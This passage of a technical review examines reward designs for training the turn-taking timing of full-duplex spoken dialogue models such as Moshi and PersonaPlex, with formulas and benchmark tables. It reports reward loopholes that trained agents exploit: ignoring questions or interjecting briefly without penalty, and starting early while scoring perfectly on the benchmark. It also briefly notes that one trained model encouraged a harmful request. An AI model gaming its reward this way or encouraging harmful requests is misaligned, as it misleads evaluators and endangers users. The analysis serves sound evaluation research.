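ASPIRin, which Hsiao and colleagues released in April 2026, turns the same balance into an explicit formula. A speech recogniser marks when the user is talking, and software divides the agent's output into *K* utterances. The reward is the product of an interruption score and a response score:

$$R_{\text{int}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[o_k\le 1.0],\qquad R_{\text{re}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[l_k\le 1.0],\qquad R=R_{\text{int}}\,R_{\text{re}}$$

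Here *oₖ* is how many seconds the agent's utterance overlaps the user's speech, and *lₖ* is how many seconds pass between the end of the user's most recent utterance and the start of the agent's. The term in bold is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent makes four utterances. One overlaps the user for 1.5 seconds and another starts two seconds late. Both scores are 0.75, so the reward, which is their product, is 0.56. An agent that always interrupts for more than a second gets zero however fast it is, whereas averaging the two scores could still give it 0.5.

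A one-second tolerance allows backchannels and gives the agent time to stop when the user interrupts, but it also allows some clear mistakes. In the invented example below, the user speaks until 2.0 seconds, pauses for 0.8 seconds, then continues from 2.8 to 5.0 seconds. Each row shows a different response from the agent.

| Agent speaks | Overlap | Latency | Interruption score | Response score | Reward |
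|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2–3.6 s, during the pause and beyond | 0.8 s | 0.2 s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.2–4.2 s, during the pause and beyond | 1.4 s | 0.2 s | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5.3–6.7 s, after the user finishes | 0 s | 0.3 s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6.2–7.6 s, after the user finishes | 0 s | 1.2 s | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that starts at 2.2 seconds and speaks for 1.4 seconds gets the maximum reward of 1. A pause test would count the same response as a takeover, because the agent spoke for more than a second when it should have waited. Training can never favour waiting over this mistake, because waiting cannot earn more than 1. A prompt answer at 5.3 seconds earns the same reward, and a careful answer at 6.2 seconds earns less.

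The response score does not penalize an agent for starting to speak during the Candor pauses that Lin and colleagues use, because none of them lasts more than a second and the agent is therefore always within the latency limit. Only the interruption score can penalize this error, and only if the agent talks over the user for more than a second after the pause ends.

The example assumes that the software splits the user's speech at the pause. If it treated everything from 0.0 to 5.0 seconds as one utterance, all 1.4 seconds of the agent's speech would count as overlap and the response would fail. As with preference pairs, how speech is divided can determine whether training encourages an interruption.

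The formula also counts only utterances that the agent makes, so a missed turn doesn't lower the reward. If a user asks five questions, an agent that answers one promptly and ignores the rest gets a reward of 1, while an agent that answers four promptly and the fifth after 1.3 seconds gets 0.8.

The formula can also penalise a good backchannel. Suppose a user has been telling a story for six seconds without a break, and the agent says "mm-hm". The overlap is short enough, but the user's last *completed* utterance ended more than six seconds ago, so the response rule, read literally, would treat the "mm-hm" as a very late reply.

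### Training only the choice to speak

Ordinary GRPO changes the probability of the individual tokens (word pieces and blanks) that Moshi generates in its text stream. If a well-timed reply happens to begin with "you know", training makes both the timing and that phrase more likely.

ASPIRin replaces this choice among thousands of tokens with a choice between silence, which covers the blanks, and speech, which covers everything else. For each state it adds up the model's raw scores, called logits, and converts the two totals into probabilities:

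$$z'_{\text{speech}}=\sum_{v\,\in\,\text{words}} z(v),\qquad \pi'(\text{speech})=\frac{e^{z'_{\text{speech}}}}{e^{z'_{\text{speech}}}+e^{z'_{\text{silence}}}}$$

Here *z*(*v*) is the logit of token *v*. When training favours speech, it directly raises every word's logit by the same amount. This direct effect leaves the words' relative probabilities unchanged, but they can still shift indirectly because all the tokens depend on shared parameters.

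The published formula adds the words' logits, which is not the same as adding their probabilities. If the blank has a logit of 2 and ten words have a logit of 1 each, the model would choose silence 21% of the time, but the formula gives 0.03%. If the training code follows the formula, the probability it adjusts could be far from the model's real chance of speaking. Adding the words' probabilities would avoid this.

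The penalty that keeps the model close to its frozen copy also applies only to the choice between speech and silence. Nothing in the objective directly protects the model's choice of words, so the method relies on training leaving that choice unchanged.

With only two states, "mm-hm" and a full answer count as the same action. Hsiao and colleagues suggest that future work give backchannels their own state.

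Each GRPO group in the experiment contained two responses. Whenever their rewards differ, the advantages are +1 and −1, so the reward behaves much like a preference label. In the example above, if a group contained the 1.4-second interruption and the answer at 6.2 seconds, the interruption would receive the full +1 advantage. If the answer came at 5.3 seconds instead, the group would provide no training signal about timing, because both responses earn a reward of 1.

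### How ordinary GRPO went wrong

Hsiao and colleagues trained Moshi on 43 hours of natural conversation, divided into about 1,300 two-minute clips. They left out clips in which people spoke less than half the time. They compared ASPIRin with ordinary GRPO and with supervised training, which imitates the recordings. Every version in the table has the three-second prompt delay that already halved the original model's takeover rate in pauses.

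| Measure (better direction) | Before training | Supervised training | Ordinary GRPO | ASPIRin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover in synthetic pauses (low) | 0.467 | 0.540 | 0.642 | 0.482 |
| Takeover in Candor pauses (low) | 0.495 | 0.639 | 0.704 | 0.486 |
| Takeover in backchannel clips (low) | 0.436 | 0.927 | 0.709 | 0.364 |
| Backchannel divergence (low) | 0.705 | 0.870 | 0.854 | 0.752 |
| Takeover at ends of turns (high) | 0.748 | 0.723 | 0.857 | 0.765 |
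| Response latency, seconds (low) | 0.161 | 0.355 | 0.153 | 0.273 |
| Takeover after interruptions (high) | 0.901 | 0.625 | 0.953 | 0.941 |
| Latency after interruptions, seconds (low) | 1.159 | 1.970 | 0.614 | 0.992 |
| Relevance of that reply, 0–5 (high) | 3.894 | 0.440 | 3.247 | 3.734 |

After ordinary GRPO, Moshi took over in 152 of the 216 Candor pauses, up from 107. It also answered more finished turns, but it became worse at distinguishing them from pauses. The difference between its takeover rates at the ends of turns and in Candor pauses fell from 0.253 to 0.153.

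The total reward rose during this training because the response score improved enough to outweigh the interruption score, which fluctuated and drifted lower. This can happen because the reward is the product of the two scores. If the interruption score falls from 0.9 to 0.7 while the response score rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the reward rises from 0.45 to 0.56. Hsiao and colleagues conclude that a plateau in the total reward is not a reliable sign that training should stop. Developers would need to track each score separately and also run a pause test during training, since the interruption score misses short intrusions.

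The model's language also got worse. When a user suggested talking about exercise routines, the GRPO version rambled about a friend's dog and said "you know" eight times in one reply. Hsiao and colleagues measured this repetition as the share of word sequences in a response that duplicate earlier ones:

$$\text{repetition}_n = 1-\frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences}}$$

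"You know what you know" contains four two-word sequences, three of them different, so its two-word repetition is 25%. Repetition averaged 11.7% for two-word sequences and 7.2% for three-word sequences with ordinary GRPO, compared with 5.4% and 2.9% with ASPIRin. The paper gives no repetition figures for Moshi before training, so it is unclear whether ASPIRin avoided the problem entirely or only reduced it.

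After ordinary GRPO, the average relevance of replies was still 3.247 out of 5, so many of them must have made sense, although Hsiao and colleagues call the result a collapse. Supervised training reduced relevance much further, to 0.440, and produced strings of unrelated words. Such a poor result from imitating human conversation suggests that the data or the training settings were a poor fit for Moshi, which makes supervised training a weak comparison.

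### Whether the reward or the method was at fault

Both GRPO versions used the same reward, so loopholes in that reward can't by themselves explain why only one version deteriorated. Hsiao and colleagues attribute the deterioration to training individual tokens, which forces the model to learn timing and wording from a single signal. This explanation is consistent with the repetition, since ordinary GRPO reinforces whatever words accompany a quick reply.

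ASPIRin may also have done less harm because it changed the model less. Most of its scores stayed close to those of the untrained model, and Hsiao and colleagues describe its progress as more conservative. All versions used the same learning rate, and ordinary GRPO might have done better with a lower one. Comparing the two methods at the same total reward would help separate these explanations.

Token-level training doesn't always make an agent intrusive. Ohashi and colleagues also applied GRPO to Moshi's text tokens, but they explicitly rewarded silence in pauses and added a reward for reply quality. The takeover rate in Candor pauses fell from 0.528 to 0.417 in the run that did better on this test. In *AdaptDuplex* (2026), a final stage of GRPO lowered the same rate slightly for another full-duplex model, from 0.291 to 0.284. Ordinary GRPO therefore seems to have failed in the ASPIRin study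 because it combined token-level training with a reward that barely discourages speaking in pauses.

### How large ASPIRin's gains are

ASPIRin clearly did better than ordinary GRPO, but its advantage over the delayed model it started from is small and mixed. After training, Moshi took over in two fewer Candor pauses, two more synthetic pauses and four fewer backchannel clips. It responded to two more finished turns and about eight more interruptions. The largest change in rate was for backchannel clips, where takeovers fell from 0.436 to 0.364, but a difference of four clips out of 55 could easily be chance. Its backchannel timing became less like that of human listeners, and its replies to interruptions became slightly less relevant.

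Other laboratories' measurements of untrained Moshi differ by more than these gains. Ohashi and colleagues, who also gave Moshi time to finish its opening phrase, measured a takeover rate of 0.255 in the backchannel clips after correcting a fault in the official script. *HiPLEX* (2026), a later study of reinforcement learning for the same model, reports 0.473. By the corrected measurement, untrained Moshi would appear to beat ASPIRin's 0.364. Hsiao and colleagues' own comparison is fairer because they tested both versions in the same way, but a developer can't treat the difference between ASPIRin's published scores and another laboratory's baseline as an effect of training.

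### What listeners could add

Hsiao and colleagues evaluated ASPIRin with Full-Duplex-Bench, GPT-4o's ratings and measures of repetition, but did not run a listening test. The case against ordinary GRPO is still strong, because the model trained with it took over in 45 more Candor pauses and gave more repetitive, less relevant replies. Few users would want this, although only user ratings could show how much it would bother them.

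The lack of listeners matters more for the claim that ASPIRin improved on the delayed model. ASPIRin answered interruptions 0.17 seconds sooner than that model and ordinary turns 0.11 seconds later, and the benchmark provides no way to weigh one against the other. The slower replies may do no harm, since their average of 0.273 seconds is still quick by human standards.

A listening test could easily miss the change in pauses. If the two versions differed in only two of the 216 Candor clips, a listener would hear about 108 pauses, on average, for each difference. It would be more useful to have people talk to the delayed model, the ordinary GRPO version and ASPIRin without knowing which was which, and press a button whenever the agent cut in before they had finished. The button presses would also show whether people mind an intrusion of 0.8 seconds, which ASPIRin's reward does not count.

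## Rewards that score several timing behaviours at once

ASPIRin's two rules let an agent speak briefly in a pause or ignore a question without losing any reward. Developers can prevent this by giving each behaviour its own reward, as four studies from 2026 do, but the rewards then start to resemble the benchmarks. If training penalises an agent for speaking for more than a second in a pause, and the test counts the same thing, a better score shows that the training worked but not that the agent is better to talk to. Evidence of that has to come from something the training did not reward directly, such as a live conversation or listeners' ratings.

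### Four rewards and a check on content

Ohashi and colleagues cut short segments from recorded conversations and had the agent take one speaker's place. Each segment contains a pause, the end of a turn, an opportunity to backchannel or an interruption, and each of these has its own reward. The pause reward favours silence, and the turn-taking reward favours a prompt reply.

The backchannel reward compares the agent's short sounds with those of the person it replaced. *HiPLEX*, a later study that adopts this reward, describes it as an F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms. To match, the agent's sound must come within a second of the person's, and any longer speech counts as a false alarm. If the person backchannelled three times, an agent that matches two of these and adds one elsewhere scores 0.67. An agent that murmurs ten times and matches all three scores 0.46, so unlike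 a simple count, this reward doesn't favour constant murmuring.

A language model also rates a transcript of each response, so that the agent can't improve its timing by talking nonsense. Ohashi and colleagues trained Moshi and PersonaPlex this way, once on the Fisher telephone calls and once on Seamless, a more varied collection of two-person conversations.

| PersonaPlex on Full-Duplex-Bench (better direction) | Before | Trained on Fisher | Trained on Seamless |
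|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover in Candor pauses (low) | 0.444 | 0.361 | 0.356 |
| Takeover at ends of turns (high) | 0.958 | 0.950 | 0.975 |
| Response latency, seconds (low) | 0.219 | 0.079 | 0.086 |
| Takeover in backchannel clips (low) | 0.182 | 0.127 | 0.073 |
| Backchannels per second (high) | 0.046 | 0.122 | 0.112 |
| Relevance of replies to interruptions, 0–5 (high) | 4.500 | 4.520 | 4.533 |

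PersonaPlex replied faster at the ends of turns and spoke less often in pauses. An agent that had only become more eager or more cautious about speaking would have improved on one of these measures and got worse on the other. PersonaPlex also backchannelled more than twice as often, which counts as an improvement on the benchmark, though listeners might not consider it one.

To find out what each reward contributed, the researchers removed them one at a time from Moshi's training on Fisher. The last column shows the fluency rating for everyday tasks in Full-Duplex-Bench-v2, the live test with GPT-Realtime as the examiner.

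| Rewards used | Takeover in pauses | Response latency (s) | Relevance, 0–5 | Live fluency, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.42 | 0.12 | 3.58 | 3.40 |
| All except pauses | 0.74 | 0.05 | 3.66 | 3.14 |
| All except turn endings | 0.29 | 0.30 | 3.28 | 3.41 |
| All except backchannels | 0.47 | 0.22 | 3.67 | 3.61 |
| All except interruptions | 0.39 | 0.14 | 3.42 | 3.28 |
| All except content | 0.48 | 0.17 | 3.05 | 3.00 |

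Without the pause reward, Moshi spoke at almost every opportunity, and without the turn-ending reward it became slow to respond. Removing the content check lowered the live fluency rating most. Removing the backchannel reward made Moshi's backchannels less like people's, but raised its fluency rating by 0.21 points. An increase that small could be due to chance, but it gives no evidence that the backchannel reward helped in live conversation.

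All four timing rewards correspond to tests in Full-Duplex-Bench, so the live test is better evidence of a general improvement. PersonaPlex's fluency rating rose by 0.67 to 0.90 points in the four task families after training on Seamless, and Moshi's rose by 0.01 to 0.76. PersonaPlex's rating fell from 3.84 to 3.70 in the safety tasks after training on Fisher, although Ohashi and colleagues say that fluency improved throughout.

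In the live test, OpenAI's speech detector kept cutting the examiner off when the agent made a faint sound, so the researchers withheld the agent's audio whenever the examiner was speaking. The examiner therefore couldn't react to a badly placed "mm-hm" or an interruption, although the judge model could still find the overlap in the transcript.

Training on Fisher also made PersonaPlex handle harmful requests less well. The original model had already failed to refuse one such request, and the trained version replied with "Yeah" and encouraging murmurs. Ohashi and colleagues attribute this to the cooperative style of the telephone calls. Kyutai released the version of Moshi trained on Seamless as *moshika-rl-seamless*. In its documentation, the developers suggest adding rewards for safety and warn that writing a rule for every behaviour becomes harder as the number of behaviours grows.

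The study had no human raters. Ohashi and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work.

### A second laboratory's results

The HiPLEX researchers downloaded and retested the models that Ohashi and colleagues trained on Seamless. Each cell below gives the takeover rate before and after training, and lower is better throughout.

| Model and test | Ohashi and colleagues | HiPLEX researchers |
|---|---|---|
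| Moshi, Candor pauses | 0.528 → 0.463 | 0.579 → 0.597 |
| Moshi, synthetic pauses | 0.445 → 0.307 | 0.416 → 1.000 |
| Moshi, backchannel clips | 0.255 → 0.145 | 0.473 → 0.255 |
| PersonaPlex, Candor pauses | 0.444 → 0.356 | 0.426 → 0.384 |
| PersonaPlex, synthetic pauses | 0.482 → 0.350 | 0.847 → 0.818 |
| PersonaPlex, backchannel clips | 0.182 → 0.073 | 0.218 → 0.145 |

The improvement in the backchannel clips appeared in both laboratories. PersonaPlex's improvement in Candor pauses shrank by about half, and Moshi's disappeared.

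Moshi's takeover rate of 1.000 in synthetic pauses seems to come from greetings. The pause in these clips falls only a second or two after the start, so the benchmark can count an opening "Hello" as a takeover. When the HiPLEX researchers left greetings out, the rate fell to 0.292 for the trained model and 0.263 for the untrained one. The untrained model's published rate is closest to their result with greetings, and the trained model's is closest to their result without them. They don't claim to know which settings Ohashi and colleagues used. In their own results, though, training did not improve Moshi's handling of synthetic pauses when both versions were treated the same way.

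The test of turn endings had a similar problem. Moshi's takeover rate rose from 0.387 to 0.992 after training, but in 99% of the clips the trained model had started talking before the user finished. HiPLEX therefore also reports a stricter measure that counts only words begun after the user's turn ended. By that measure, the share of clips with a substantial response rose from 9% to 57%, which is still a large improvement, although some of those words may continue a sentence that Moshi had begun too early.

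The trained Moshi was also the fast agent whose timing Fukuda and colleagues found no measurably closer to people's than a much slower agent's.

### Training around selected events

DuplexPO, from *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, trains only on short windows around the points where a person spoke in a recording, instead of giving one reward to a whole response. Each window opens one second before the person starts speaking and closes two seconds after they stop, or sooner if another event is close.

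Suppose the person said "Yes, at seven" from 10.0 to 11.2 seconds. The agent receives the real conversation up to 9.0 seconds. In the window from 9.0 to 13.2 seconds, it decides for itself whether to speak every 80 milliseconds, or about 50 times. The agent goes through each such window four times, and GRPO compares the four rewards.

The reward for a window is a weighted sum,

$$R = \lambda_{\text{on}} m_{\text{on}} R_{\text{on}} + \lambda_{\text{bc}} m_{\text{bc}} R_{\text{bc}} + \lambda_{\text{off}} m_{\text{off}} R_{\text{off}} + \lambda_{\text{reg}} R_{\text{reg}}$$

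where each λ is a weight and each *m* is 1 if the term applies to that window and 0 if it doesn't. The onset term scores when the agent starts:

$$R_{\text{on}} = \exp\left(-\frac{\tau^2}{2\sigma(\tau)^2}\right)$$

Here τ is the agent's starting time minus the person's, so it is negative if the agent starts early. The width σ is smaller for early starts, so their reward falls faster. An agent that never speaks gets zero. The paper doesn't give the widths, so the example below assumes 0.3 seconds for early starts and 0.6 for late ones.

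| Distance from the person's start | Reward if early | Reward if late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 s | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 s | 0.03 | 0.41 |

With these widths, the term penalises starting 0.4 seconds early as much as starting 0.8 seconds late. Like M3-DuplexBench's error measure, it treats one person's timing as correct.

The backchannel term gives the full reward of 1 if any part of the agent's speech falls inside the person's backchannel. Otherwise it falls with the distance *d* to the nearest part of the agent's speech:

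$$R_{\text{bc}} = e^{-\alpha d}$$

On its own, this term would give full marks to an agent that talked through the whole window. A separate penalty of 0.5 discourages overlong backchannels, but saying nothing also loses 0.5. If all the terms had equal weight, an agent that talked too long in the right place would score 0.5 and a silent one −0.5, so talking too long would still be better than missing the backchannel.

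The yielding term penalises speech that continues after the user interrupts:

$$R_{\text{off}} = -\min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\ \ell-\ell^*)}{H}\right)$$

where ℓ is how long the agent keeps talking, ℓ* is the time allowed, and *H* sets how quickly the penalty grows. With an allowance of 0.24 seconds and *H* set to 1 second for illustration, an agent that stops after 0.74 seconds gets −0.5. The regularisation term adds up fixed penalties for a list of unwanted patterns, to a maximum of 1. The published settings include penalties for missed events, unwarranted starts and floor-grabbing backchannels.

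Every window contains a point where the person spoke, so complete silence is never the right choice. The agent can still learn to wait from the one second before the person starts speaking. Ohashi and colleagues' training, by contrast, includes segments where silence earns the reward.

### What DuplexPO improved

The table compares DuplexPO with two versions of the same model that had no reinforcement learning. One was trained mainly on synthetic conversations with an assistant. The other was also trained to imitate the Fisher and Seamless recordings that DuplexPO used. The first two result columns cover new conversations from Fisher and Seamless, in that order, and the last three cover the hesitant requests in Full-Duplex-Bench-v3.

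| Model | Distance from the person's start (s) | Turns ended in time | Starts that interrupt | Yields | Response latency (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 1.99 / 2.16 | 76.5% / 69.0% | 12% | 71.9% | 0.44 |
| PersonaPlex | 1.50 / 1.77 | 80.3% / 79.6% | 15% | 66.7% | 1.41 |
| Assistant training only | 0.98 / 1.22 | 92.1% / 78.5% | 8% | 64.8% | 7.33 |
| With imitation of people | 1.14 / 1.34 | 78.9% / 63.0% | 4% | 93.3% | 14.24 |
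| DuplexPO | 0.69 / 1.03 | 98.7% / 93.6% | 5% | 100% | 0.24 |

The imitation-only model shows why no single timing score is enough. It interrupted in only 4% of its starts and yielded in 93.3% of cases, so it would look like an excellent listener on those scores alone, but it took an average of 14.24 seconds to reply. The benchmark still counted it as answering every request because each recording ends with 30 seconds of room sound. A real user would probably have repeated the question or given up long before the reply came.

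DuplexPO was almost as good at avoiding interruptions and replied in a quarter of a second. This is the better evidence for the method, because DuplexPO wasn't trained on these recordings and an agent can't get both results just by replying sooner or waiting longer. But the interruption rate excludes any start that falls in a user's pause or in the last half-second of a stretch of speech, so an agent that began talking whenever a hesitant speaker paused could still have a low rate. The yield rate partly addresses this, because it measures whether the agent stops before the user resumes, but an agent that starts and stops within a pause may still annoy the speaker.

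The results on Fisher and Seamless are less independent, because training rewarded the agent for starting close to the person's starting time and the first column measures the same thing. The test conversations were new, so the model had not memorised them. Some samples were also small. The share of backchannels that ended in time on Fisher rose from 57.1% to 100%, but the published percentages suggest that there were only about 14 backchannels.

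DuplexPO did not seem to harm the model's other abilities. The model's accuracy on one set of spoken questions rose from 72.0% to 75.3%, and it improved slightly on the other seven general tests. These tests were independent of the timing reward, so they are good evidence that the content of the model's answers did not get worse.

### A learned reward and a DPO version

The same paper tests a learned alternative to the formulas. A separate model, SoulX-Duplug, labelled each moment of the user's audio with a state such as idle or speaking. The reward depended on how well the agent's decisions suited those states, not on when the person had replied.

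| Training | Distance from the person's start (s) | Turns ended in time | Backchannels ended in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1.14 / 1.34 | 78.9% / 63.0% | 57.1% / 63.4% |
| Learned reward | 1.22 / 1.32 | 81.6% / 67.6% | 50.0% / 74.0% |
| DuplexPO's formulas, with DPO | 0.81 / 1.00 | 93.6% / 77.8% | 71.4% / 84.7% |
| DuplexPO's formulas, with GRPO | 0.69 / 1.03 | 98.7% / 93.6% | 100% / 93.3% |

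On Seamless, the second figure in each cell, the learned reward did slightly better than imitation on all three measures. On Fisher it improved only one. The paper's comparison on Fisher makes the learned reward look better than it was, because it repeats the imitation model's Seamless figures. The paper concludes that the learned labels are too coarse to guide individual decisions. That may be true, but the test also favours the formulas, which reward the agent for matching the same starting times that the test uses. Listeners might have found less difference between the learned reward and the formulas.

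The DPO version was trained on pairs of the highest-reward and lowest-reward responses in each window. It started speaking at nearly the same times as the GRPO version but was worse at stopping. The researchers attribute the difference to the two middle responses, which DPO discards. On Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, the DPO version interrupted slightly less than the GRPO version (4% against 5%) but also yielded less often (93.3% against 100%).

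### The claim about user experience

The DuplexPO abstract says that better timing scores are reflected in better user experience. The evidence is that Gemini 3.0 Pro preferred DuplexPO to the model with only assistant training in 20 of 26 Fisher conversations and in 264 of the 381 Seamless conversations where it had a preference.

Gemini received timestamped transcripts and a summary for each agent, which listed the total overlap with the user, the number of overlaps, how often the user interrupted the agent, and the agent's median pause before replying. Because it was instructed to penalise excessive overlap and delayed feedback, Gemini could have based many of its choices on the summary, which contains much the same information as the timing scores. The one-second shift test, which left out the summary, suggests that Gemini can use timestamps alone, but it doesn't show how often Gemini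 would have chosen DuplexPO without the summary.

No users took part, and none of the paper's twelve appendices contains a listening test. The result is evidence that a judge model preferred DuplexPO's timing, but we don't know whether people would.

### HiPLEX's separate rewards for timing and words

HiPLEX separates the agent's choice between producing a word and producing one of two kinds of blank from its choice of which word to produce. Timing rewards train the first choice and a content reward trains the second. Unlike ASPIRin's published formula, HiPLEX's adds up the words' probabilities, so the result matches the model's actual chance of producing a word.

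There are 13 timing rewards: three for turn endings, two for pauses, five for backchannels and three for interruptions. Two of the rewards for turn endings depend on the delay *d* before a reply longer than a second:

$$r_{\text{onset}} = e^{-d^2/(2\times 0.8^2)} + 0.3\,e^{-d/4}, \qquad r_{\text{delay}} = -\frac{d}{\text{time left in the window}}$$

The table gives the paper's own example, with five seconds left in the window.

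| Agent's reply | Onset reward | Delay reward |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1.30 | 0 |
| After 0.4 s | 1.15 | −0.08 |
| After 3 s | 0.14 | −0.60 |
| None | −0.50 | −1.00 |

The onset reward strongly favours a prompt reply, but a late reply still earns more than silence. The third reward penalises speech before the user has finished. GRPO then normalises each reward separately across 16 attempts.

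HiPLEX also applies each reward only to certain decisions. Suppose the user finishes at 5.0 seconds and the agent replies at 8.0. Ordinary GRPO would discourage every decision in the response, including the one to start speaking. HiPLEX discourages only the decisions to wait between 5.0 and 8.0 seconds. If the reply is well timed, HiPLEX reinforces the decision to start speaking.

The researchers trained Moshi three times with HiPLEX and three times with their own version of Ohashi and colleagues' method, which uses ordinary GRPO. The last column shows a single run of ordinary GRPO at HiPLEX's learning rate, which was four times the rate used in the other GRPO runs.

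| Measure (better direction) | Ordinary GRPO, average | HiPLEX, average | Ordinary GRPO, higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover in Candor pauses (low) | 0.495 | 0.329 | 0.431 |
| Takeover in backchannel clips (low) | 0.297 | 0.109 | 0.000 |
| Latency after interruptions, seconds (low) | 0.631 | 0.466 | 0.464 |
| Relevance of that reply, 0–5 (high) | 3.93 | 3.91 | 3.89 |

HiPLEX's advantage in pauses is fairly convincing, since it appeared in all three pairs of runs and partly remained when ordinary GRPO used the higher learning rate. Its other two advantages disappeared with that change, so they may have had little to do with separating timing from words.

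Separation alone also failed to protect the content. Both parts of the decision depend on the same parameters, so training one can change the other. When the researchers removed the content reward, the relevance of HiPLEX's replies fell from 4.08 to 2.33, and the share of repeated three-word sequences rose from 0.2% to 9.8%. With ordinary GRPO, removing the content reward lowered relevance only from 3.94 to 3.86.

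Timing rewards could also make an agent go quiet. With Moshi's settings, PersonaPlex learned to avoid mistakes by saying almost nothing, so the researchers had to give more weight to replying. In another experiment, they applied the rewards to randomly chosen decisions, and Moshi took over in only 2.8% of pauses but also answered only 6.7% of finished turns.

### How closely HiPLEX's rewards match its test

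HiPLEX's training rules and Full-Duplex-Bench's scoring rules are very similar for some behaviours.

| Behaviour | What HiPLEX rewards or penalises | What Full-Duplex-Bench measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | penalty for speech of 1 s or more | takeovers, meaning speech of at least 1 s or more than three words |
| End of turn | reward for a longer reply soon after the end | takeovers anywhere in the clip, and latency |
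| Backchannel | reward for sounds of up to 1 s near a person's backchannels, penalty for longer speech | takeovers, frequency and timing |
| Interruption | penalty for talking over the user, reward for replying soon afterwards | takeovers, latency and relevance |

The pause rules are almost identical, so the lower takeover rate mainly shows that Moshi learned the rule and could apply it to new recordings. The rules for turn endings differ more, which exposes a weakness in the benchmark. After HiPLEX training, Moshi began speaking before the user finished in every clip, yet its scores looked perfect, with every finished turn answered at an average latency of zero. PersonaPlex's official takeover rate at turn endings fell from 0.882 to 0.714, but it spoke early less often. When the researchers counted only words after the user's turn, its responses rose from 34.5% to 47.1% of clips.

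The researchers also compared the agents' timing with the full range of human timing in Seamless and Fisher. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which the values in one set would have to move to match those in another. If people's gaps are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 seconds and an agent's are 0.3, 0.8 and 1.3, pairing them in order gives differences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. The distance is the average of these differences, 0.4 seconds.

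| Distance from people (lower is closer) | Moshi | Ordinary GRPO | HiPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn timing | 4.698 | 1.781 | 0.902 |
| Backchannel rate | 1.798 | 1.512 | 0.327 |
| Backchannel length | 0.292 | 0.266 | 0.238 |
| Speech in pauses | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.080 |

This comparison is more independent than the takeover rate, because an agent that always answered instantly or never spoke in a pause would not match people perfectly. HiPLEX came closest on three of the four measures. But unanswered turns count as gaps of six seconds, so much of the improvement in turn timing may come from answering more often. The training recordings came from Seamless, one of the two collections used to set the human standard. The distance ignores context, like comparisons of averages. The main results include no listener ratings.

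### CharDuplex and its simulated user

All the training described so far uses recordings, so the user never reacts to the agent. *CharDuplex* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to play a character in conversation with a simulated user. As in τ-Voice, a language model and a speech synthesiser play the user, and the conversation advances in short steps. In *CharDuplex*, each step lasts 160 milliseconds and a conversation lasts up to 41.6 seconds. At each step, the simulated user receives only the words the agent would have had time to say, so it can interrupt a reply partway through.

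A judge model scores the conversation from 0 to 1 for general quality and again for how well the agent stays in character. Two further rewards concern timing:

$$r = \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{d}{D}\right)$$

For replies, *d* is the delay after the user's turn and *D* is 2 seconds. For interruptions, *d* is the time the agent takes to stop speaking and *D* is 0.64 seconds. A reply after 0.5 seconds scores 0.75, and a reply after 3 seconds scores 0. Failing to reply, or to stop when interrupted, scores −1. The total reward is the sum of all four scores.

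Neither timing reward penalises the agent for cutting in while the user is talking, although the judge of general quality receives timing statistics and could take this into account. The agent produces no sound during this stage of training, so its speaking time is estimated by assuming 3.4 words per second. The real timing could differ if the agent speaks faster or slower than that.

| Measure (better direction) | Before | After |
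|---|---|---|
| Average score for playing a character (high) | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Takeover in Candor pauses (low) | 0.815 | 0.815 |
| Takeover in backchannel clips (low) | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Takeover at ends of turns (high) | 0.840 | 0.857 |
| Response latency, seconds (low) | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Latency after interruptions, seconds (low) | 0.558 | 0.565 |

Timing hardly changed, even where the reward and the test measure nearly the same thing. Replies became 3 milliseconds slower on average. The agent answered two more of the 119 finished turns and took over in four more backchannel clips. Wu and colleagues report that removing both timing rewards made turn-taking slightly worse, and conclude that the rewards help preserve what the agent had already learned. They give no figures for that comparison, so the effect could be due to chance.

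The effect may be small partly because the agent already replied quickly, leaving little to gain from a reward for speed. Its obvious weakness was speaking in 81.5% of pauses, which neither timing reward addresses. The simulated user may also have added noise. The eight conversations in each GRPO group begin with the same character and first remark, but the user can then behave differently in each, so part of the difference in their rewards comes from the user.
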